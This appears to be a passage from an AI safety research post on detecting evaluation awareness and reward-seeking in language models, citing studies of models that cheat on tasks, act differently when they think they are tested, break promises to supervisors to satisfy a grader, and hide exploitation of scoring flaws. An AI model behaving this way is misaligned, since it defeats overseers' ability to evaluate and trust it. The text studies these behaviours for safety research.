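Some people value breakdowns because models now easily recognise ordinary tests. They argue that a model that can no longer follow a conversation can't keep up a pretence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs of the model treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the models' behaviour changed as a result.

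But a model too impaired to keep up an act may also be unable to pursue a hidden goal. Both require the model to keep track of its situation, so a breakdown that disables one will probably disable the other.

A tester can instead leave the model intact and change one fact it is given. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. With one added line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. The comparison still shows a fluent, competent model behaving differently according to what it has read about its situation, which gibberish could not show.

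*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a more thorough test of this kind. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader, the process that scores its work, will reward. It is hard to tell apart from a well-intentioned model because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't solve the problem, since models sometimes recognise this as a trap.

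The team therefore changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The difference between their rates of broken promises measures how much the model follows the grader.

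They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three copies of another model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. An earlier version of the method, which described only one party's wishes, had failed this check. The models tended to assume that the party they cared about wanted the same thing.

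The method is limited because fine-tuning on invented documents itself changes the model. Both sets of documents seem to have made honesty more prominent, which lowered the early version's rate of broken promises regardless of which behaviour the grader favoured. The team also claims results only for the kinds of task they tested. They discarded the output when fine-tuning left a model producing garbled text.

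Breakdown tests need the same kind of validation, and a suitable model is available. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a model trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal that it does so. Researchers could put this model and an ordinary version of it through endless repetition, high temperatures and self-conversation, then give the transcripts to judges who don't know which model wrote them. If breakdowns uncover hidden aims, the judges should tell the two models apart more often from these transcripts than from ordinary conversations.
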